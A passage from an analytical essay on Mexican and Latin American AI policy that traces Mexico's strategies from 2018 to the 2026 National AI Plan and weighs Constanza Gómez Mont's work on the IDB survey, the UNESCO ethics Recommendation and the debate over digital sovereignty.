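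The 2025 edition of the readiness index placed Mexico 77th of 195, according to El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026), which reports on a study by the Canadian research centre CIGI. That edition scores different components, so the fall from 68th may not mean much. Mexico scored 35 points for policy capacity, the lowest of the ten emerging economies in the study, while Brazil scored 88. Yet Mexico came second of the ten on an IMF index of how ready whole economies are for AI. Its weakness seems to lie more in government than in the wider economy.

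### From ANIA to the 2026 plan

ANIA presented itself in the Senate in April 2023, when the federal executive was doing little on AI. It proposed an agenda for 2024–2030 in May 2024. The OECD's country page, *AI initiatives from Mexico*, describes the proposal as a joint effort by experts from government, business, universities and civil society, coordinated by ANIA in collaboration with UNESCO. The register's entry for the *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030* records no evaluation.

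That year, UNESCO recommended that Mexico first map who works on AI, then put together a legal framework and decide which bodies govern the field. A national strategy would follow, covering cybersecurity, ethics, education and retraining, and infrastructure.

Claudia Sheinbaum became president in October 2024 and took more interest in technology than López Obrador had. In November 2024, a reform created a science ministry, Secihti, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The new government set up a digital agency, the ATDT, whose main job is to move government procedures online. According to Mexico Business News' *Mexico’s Launches 2025 Plan for Tech, Cybersecurity, Training* (2025), the agency's plan for 2025 focused on three national centres, for public technology, cybersecurity and the training of public servants.

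The government was slow to deliver at first. Sheinbaum had promised a national AI laboratory by October 2025, but it did not appear. In November the economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, presented a Mexican language model called KAL without code, benchmarks or technical documentation. A column in Mexico Business News (2025) wrote that very little was working that December.

Secihti and the ATDT issued an ethics declaration, the *Principios de Chapultepec*, on 29 January 2026. It starts from the view that technological advances are never socially neutral. Its ten commitments include clear human responsibility for any decision that AI supports and a rule against automating what nobody can explain, according to BABL AI's *Mexico Unveils National Declaration on Ethical AI to Guide Public Policy*. Secihti and the ATDT presented the declaration at a forum meant to open a national dialogue on AI, according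 to their announcement, *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026). So the public discussion was starting after officials had finished the text, much as in 2018.

A National AI Plan followed in April, though few people noticed it until September. According to Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), its main aim is technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign companies. The plan includes about 6 billion pesos for a supercomputer named Coatlicue, a public training centre with a first intake of 10,000 students, and an "AI factory" that builds software for public services. One of the factory's products helps people find the right federal procedure by asking in everyday language. Fourteen global technology companies are partners in the training centre, so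 the sovereignty is partial.

The plan is more substantial than the March 2018 strategy because it has money for particular projects and agencies already running some of them, but it is weaker as a commitment. The jurist Pedro Salazar (2026) finds it well structured and realistic, but points out in *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* that it has no legal force and no mechanism for putting it into practice. Some of its numbers also need checking. Aristegui Noticias reports that the AI factory coordinates 100 experts. In October, Aguilar Alcántara (2026), in *Fábrica de Inteligencia Artificial de la ATDT desarrolla soluciones para mejorar servicios*, counted 20 specialists, although the larger figure may include people from other teams.

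*La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026), a column in Hora Cero, described the plan as late and called it Mexico's first national AI strategy, which suggests that the 2018 strategy was little remembered.

### Whether the coalition's ideas survived

The documents show clear continuity up to 2024. C Minds co-wrote the 2018 report and then chaired the groups that wrote the Agenda. The OECD names ANIA as one of the bodies carrying out the Agenda. UNESCO's assessment, made with ANIA, cites the 2018 report, the Agenda and the 2020 brief.

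There is little evidence after that. Undated slides on Secihti's website reuse a chart from UNESCO's assessment and list nine groups that promote AI in Mexico. The list names C Minds as a partner in fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's initiative for responsible AI, but does not mention IA2030Mx. Whoever prepared the slides knew of this work, but nothing in them shows that the ministry took a proposal from it.

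| Earlier proposal | Closest later counterpart | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| An Office for AI (2018 report) | The ATDT, which runs AI projects | Similarity only; the agency's main job is digitising procedures |
| A national AI centre (2018 report) | The AI laboratory promised for 2025; Coatlicue | Similarity only |
| Training for workers and officials (2018 report; a working group in 2019) | The public training centre | Similarity only |
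| Ethical guidelines (2018 report; a working group in 2019) | The Chapultepec declaration | Similarity only |
| An official national strategy (March 2018) | UNESCO's recommendations of 2024; the National AI Plan of 2026 | Documented as far as 2024 |
| Work with Mexicans abroad (a working group in 2019) | None in Aristegui Noticias' account of the plan | None |

Almost every country's AI plan includes training, ethical principles and more computing power, so a government that had never heard of IA2030Mx could have produced the same list. A shared unusual idea would be stronger evidence of influence, since two groups are less likely to think of it separately. The most distinctive part of the Agenda, the work with Mexicans abroad, seems to have disappeared.

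The origin of the 2026 plan also counts against the brief. Salazar writes that the ATDT produced the plan and that it began in September because the president decided it should. The coalition was supposed to end Mexican AI policy's dependence on a single office, but the policy stalled under a president who had other priorities and revived under one who was interested.

The best defence of Gómez Mont is that coalitions work indirectly, by keeping people and ideas available until a government wants them. Robles Belmont and Sued (2026) argue in *Imaginarios de la Inteligencia Artificial en México* that texts anticipating AI's future, including its place in regulation and state priorities, are important. People from the C Minds circle are still in the debate. A press digest from the Cámara de Diputados (2026), the lower house of Congress, quotes the Eon Institute's Daniela Rojas on 44 cases in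 which people used AI to discredit candidates in the 2024 elections. Indirect influence by the coalition is plausible, but it is almost impossible to distinguish from the effect of ChatGPT, which put AI on governments' agendas worldwide at about the same time.

The brief predicted that the coalition would be useful in Congress, and in 2020 its members were already taking part in legislative initiatives. Legislators have since passed some narrower reforms, Salazar notes, but no general AI law was in force by late November 2026. In a Senate bill, *Ley General Para El Uso Y Control De La Inteligencia Artificial*, Guerra (2025) dates Mexican discussion of the technology from 2018 but acknowledges little else about the debate. According to Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026), the Mexican Academy of Communication had made 58 proposals on a Senate bill, while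 two deputies were preparing another bill. López-Portillo (2026), writing in Excélsior, was still asking what kind of law the country needed in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*.

That November, specialists cited in Zócalo's *México se rezaga en inteligencia artificial por falta de coordinación* (2026) complained that the government's efforts were scattered and that the bills had not amounted to a policy. In 2018, the proposed Office for AI was meant to solve this coordination problem, and IA2030Mx took it on when the government stopped.

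## Ethics and inclusion in Latin American AI policy

Gómez Mont's work in Mexico is part of a broader argument about Latin America, the region where wealth is most unequally distributed. She thinks AI can help narrow the region's inequalities if human rights and shared benefits guide the technology from the start. Starting early matters because a welfare office, for example, will struggle to abandon a system once it has bought it and reorganised its work around it.

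Her fullest account of the region is *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues, 2020), a survey of twelve countries that she wrote with three colleagues for the IDB. It describes AI as a "supporting tool" for reaching the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and climate. This is a fairly modest claim. For example, software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment may help a clinic make better use of its doctors, but it does not give the clinic more doctors.

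The risks Gómez Mont names come mostly from systems already in use. They include bias in the data, harm to the environment, and the loss of privacy, which is most serious for people who must give the state their personal details to receive benefits.

The digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2019) was more sceptical. It argued that official enthusiasm for AI and automated decisions in the region rested on a belief that they would solve problems such as infant mortality and illiteracy faster or better than other means. That belief needs evidence in each case, because these problems often result from a lack of money or political will, which better predictions don't provide. Gómez Mont's description of AI as a "supporting tool" partly answers the objection, but a government can adopt that language and still buy software instead of providing a service.

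### The survey of twelve countries

The survey was an early product of the fAIr LAC initiative, which the IDB designed with C Minds and a group of regional experts. fAIr LAC runs pilot projects on public problems, produces tools for checking the quality of data and models, and tries to inform public debate. The survey was intended to document existing work in a field that fAIr LAC itself was meant to expand.

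The twelve countries were Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uruguay. The survey covered the largest economies but only one country in Central America and two in the Caribbean. It left out Haiti, Honduras and Nicaragua, which are among the poorest countries in the region. The survey is therefore better evidence about places with some AI activity than about places with almost none, where the gaps that worry Gómez Mont are likely to be widest.

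The team drew on 65 experts and collected 29 use cases, many of which had trouble with data. Such a collection shows what people are attempting and what obstacles they face, but it cannot show how often these projects succeed, because fewer people are willing to describe failed ones.

Later work supports the finding about data. Scrollini, Cervantes and Mariscal (2021), in *En busca de rumbo*, reviewed AI policy in the region and drew lessons from Empatía, a programme that supported AI projects for the public good. Poor data was the biggest obstacle in most of these projects. Even those run by private organisations depended on public data, so any problems at the agency responsible affected them too. Teams that already knew the data moved faster, while some others faced delays and higher costs than expected.

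The survey also included an open poll, in which 56% of the 225 respondents named privacy and security as a concern. Because the respondents chose to take part, the share among all adults in the region could be far higher or lower.

The poll can still show that privacy worried many people who follow the subject, and that is enough reason to ask about it in a proper survey. It is much weaker evidence about people who have no internet access or have never heard of the IDB. Some of them depend on public benefits and are among the people most exposed to automated decisions.

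### Predicting pregnancies in Salta

A project in the Argentine province of Salta shows how AI for social good can go wrong. In 2018 the provincial government was promoting a system, developed with Microsoft, that was supposed to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Officials had surveyed families in poor neighbourhoods about matters such as age, ethnicity, disability and whether the home had hot water. The software looked for combinations of answers that were common among girls who had been pregnant, then scored other girls. The governor said on television that the system could identify a girl by name and address five or six years in advance, with a probability of 86%.

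Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires examined the published method and found that the test was faulty. Developers normally test a system on records held back from its training. Here the test records included near-copies of the training records, so the system could score well by matching them to records from its training. The data also recorded whether a girl was or had been pregnant, not whether she would become pregnant years later. Families may hide a teenage pregnancy from an official conducting a survey, so the records were probably biased.

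Minimum standards for data and models, like those fAIr LAC was set up to create, could have exposed the faulty test. But they would not have settled whether a government should keep even an accurate list of girls it expects to become pregnant. That depends on what officials do with the list and whether the girls and their families can refuse to be on it.

In May 2026 the IDB (2026) warned more bluntly that AI is not neutral and that automated decisions can deepen inequalities unless they include explicit fairness criteria. It called for moving from ethical principles to criteria that organisations can apply in practice. This call is close to Gómez Mont's position, and it is also an admission that much of the practical work remained undone after several years of principles.

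### Drafting the UNESCO Recommendation

Gómez Mont's most prominent work on principles was for UNESCO. In November 2019, its member states asked for a global text on AI ethics, and in March 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 experts to draft it. The South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired the group, and Gómez Mont was one of four vice-chairs.

Because of the pandemic, the experts met online. They finished a first version by early May 2020, after little more than a month. From June to August, UNESCO consulted the public and received more than 800 responses online. More than 500 people took part in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops. The consultation produced over 50,000 comments, an average of nearly 30 per participant or response, so organisations with time to go through the text line by line probably did much of the commenting. The experts then had about a month to revise the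 draft, which went to governments in September. National delegations negotiated the wording in April and June 2021, and the member states adopted the Recommendation that November.

The September 2020 draft put a "strong emphasis" on gender equality and the environment. Under the adopted text, governments should set aside public money for programmes that address gender gaps and include a gender action plan in their digital policies. Governments and companies should also assess the environmental effects of AI systems, including carbon footprint, energy use and raw material extraction.

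The draft warned that poorer countries had been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics, so the world risked neglecting local knowledge and different value systems. The adopted Recommendation asks states to cooperate on AI for development and to contribute money, expertise and data. It sets no amounts, which makes this the easiest of the three provisions to ignore.

These subjects match Gómez Mont's own interests, and her position as vice-chair is good evidence that she helped lead the work. But neither the draft nor her position shows which provisions were hers, and governments changed the text after the experts had finished.

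Gómez Mont helps carry out the gender provisions as a member of the steering committee of Women4Ethical AI, the expert platform that UNESCO set up for this purpose. The platform promotes algorithms and data that do not discriminate, shares examples of good practice and encourages girls and women to work in AI. It can advise governments and companies but cannot require them to change their AI systems.

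Her link with the OECD is looser and appears to rest on citations of her work, with no sign of a formal post. The OECD's 2022 report on AI in Latin American public sectors, published with CAF, cites the twelve-country survey, and the OECD's policy register includes the agenda that IA2030Mx produced. Her work therefore became part of the evidence that the OECD offers governments, but it did not give her a say in the OECD's decisions.

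### A region without a direction

Scrollini and colleagues published their review in the same month that UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. They described the region's AI strategies as "sin rumbo", or adrift. Governments did not agree on what counted as a strategy, and some documents presented as strategies only listed broad aims. The reviewers found that countries exchanged experience through several communities, including fAIr LAC, but that these communities did not seem to coordinate with one another or work towards a common agenda.

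The table gives the review's findings for eleven countries.

| Country | Position in November 2021 |
|---|---|
| Argentina | A 2019 plan that became a "reference document" after a change of government, with no evidence that anyone was carrying it out |
| Brazil | A strategy from April 2021, drawn up with more than 700 participants |
| Chile | A policy from October 2021, with about 70 priority actions |
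| Colombia | A 2019 policy covering AI and other technologies, with an estimated cost of about 121.6 billion pesos |
| Peru | A strategy from 2021, led by the government's digital secretariat |
| Uruguay | A 2019 strategy for digital government, reported as 70% complete |
| Mexico | The work of 2018 abandoned |
| Bolivia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Paraguay | No AI strategy |

The review incorrectly cites Gómez Mont's survey as finding AI strategies in all twelve countries. The survey described even Mexico's proposal as unfinished, and the review itself lists Costa Rica, Ecuador and Paraguay as having no strategy.

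Argentina and Uruguay offer a test of Gómez Mont's belief that broad participation can protect a plan from a change of government. Argentina developed its plan through a participatory process, but the next government shelved it. Uruguay's strategy continued after the government changed in March 2020. Uruguay had also consulted the public, so participation does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Uruguay's strategy belonged to a permanent digital government agency, which remained responsible for it after the election. Two countries are too few to prove the point, but they suggest that an agency with staff and a mandate protects a plan better than a coalition does.

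Scrollini and colleagues also give governments an option that is missing from Gómez Mont's call to lead or follow. A country can give AI a low priority, limit its harm and avoid large investments. This may be the sensible choice for a small country with weak public data. Scrollini and colleagues agree with Gómez Mont on method, since they think that involving government, business and civil society together is very probably the best approach, however ambitious a country is.

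By 2025 the region had more AI activity and better measurements of it. ILIA's *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) scores 19 countries on the conditions for AI, research and adoption, and governance. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay lead the ranking, and all three already had an AI strategy in 2021. This overlap is partly to be expected, because governance counts toward the score.

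An opinion article in Latinoamérica21 criticizes Latin America's lack of a shared framework or comprehensive protection, and expresses concern about relying on companies to regulate themselves. Some countries have gone further individually, including Peru, which passed an AI law in 2023 and issued detailed rules under it in September 2025.

The IDB has also moved towards regulation with a technical note by Levy Yeyati (2025), *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, on how countries might regulate AI. According to CaribMag Plus' *IDB* (2026), Levy Yeyati calls regulation the foundation of innovation and says that rules should enable more than they constrain and fit what a country's institutions can manage. Institutional capacity is important in a region where a small regulator might have to supervise some of the largest companies in the world.

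### The case for sovereignty

The most developed alternative to Gómez Mont's approach in Mexico is *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés et al., 2024), published in August 2024, between Sheinbaum's election and her inauguration. The paper addressed its proposals to the incoming president, among others. Its nine authors included members of a feminist research network and experts whom Mexico had nominated to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. They declared that they received no funding for the paper.

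Ricaurte and colleagues start with who gains from AI, arguing that many poorer countries contribute natural resources, data, cheap labour and customers but have little say in how the world governs the technology. Writing ethical principles alone does not change this. They therefore want Mexico to decide which parts of the AI process it should do for itself, and to invest in public computing power, data centres and software. They define a sovereign policy as one that arises from a society's own interests, without foreign interference.

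They also object to how Mexico made its earlier plans. In their view, the March 2018 strategy concentrated on commerce and industry. They call the IA2030Mx agenda a relevant consultation exercise, but point out that its only government backing came from one official in the economy ministry, with contributions from the foreign ministry. Their main objection is that these efforts left out the people AI is most likely to harm, such as Indigenous people, migrants, people with disabilities and workers on digital platforms. They think those groups should help decide what the state builds, if anything.

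Like Gómez Mont, Ricaurte and colleagues want human rights at the centre of AI policy, and they call the UNESCO Recommendation the text with the widest global consensus. Some of the same people work in both settings. Salma Jalife, for example, signed their sovereignty paper and co-wrote the IDB study *Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Farca, Jalife and colleagues, 2026). Its keywords include digital sovereignty and public-private partnerships.

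They disagree more about how much force rules should have. Ricaurte and colleagues start from human rights treaties because these bind governments. They want specific laws on AI, penalties strong enough to deter privacy violations, limits on police and military use, and compensation for people harmed by AI systems. Ricaurte has since repeated the call for strict regulation, telling the university news site Conecta that AI "should be a public good".

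Gómez Mont has worked mainly through voluntary standards, though she does not oppose law. The UNESCO draft asks states to take "whatever legislative or other measures may be required" and argues that ethical principles can give guidance while the law catches up. This is the best reason for starting with principles, which a government can issue in months. By August 2024, Mexican legislators had introduced 43 AI initiatives without passing a general law.

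But Mexico has also tried voluntary rules, and there is no published evidence that anyone used the November 2018 guide to dispute an automated decision. The Recommendation has had a more concrete result, since UNESCO used its method to assess Mexico's readiness in 2024. An assessment can embarrass a government into acting, but it does not help someone who has lost a benefit because of a faulty system. The case for binding law is much stronger for that person.

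Sanctions of the kind Ricaurte and colleagues propose would have little effect without an independent regulator. Mexico had one, INAI, to enforce its data-protection law, but abolished it in 2025 and moved enforcement to a ministry that answers to the president. That ministry now has to police the government it belongs to, including any AI systems that other ministries run.

The sovereignty paper's concern about foreign money is reasonable, but its standard is impractical. C Minds has relied on foreign funders, and a funder can shape advice by choosing which questions to pay for. Still, the 2018 report might not have existed without British money. Canada's development research agency supported Scrollini and colleagues, who were quite critical of the region's governments. Foreign funding therefore does not reliably produce flattering advice, though neither example involves a company hoping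 to sell to the government. In Salta, Microsoft helped build the system and the province supplied the families' data, which is much closer to what Ricaurte and colleagues fear.

Full national control looks out of reach for now, since even Mexico's 2026 plan relies on global companies. A government could more easily keep some specific powers, such as control of its citizens' health records or the right to inspect any software it buys. Scrollini and colleagues recommend open algorithms in the public sector and a public register of the systems that governments use. Neither would require Mexico to build its own chips or refuse foreign grants.

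Both sides are more confident about participation than the evidence warrants. Gómez Mont's survey relied on experts and a poll of volunteers, and UNESCO's consultation probably favoured organisations with staff. The sovereignty paper is right that the people most at risk were largely absent, but it was also written by experts, and it does not show that a participatory process would produce better systems. Scrollini and colleagues reviewed how the region's governments had consulted people and judged most of the processes less than fully successful, even where participation was open. They found that besides inviting comments, governments needed to be transparent about the process, answer for the results and keep the consultation going.
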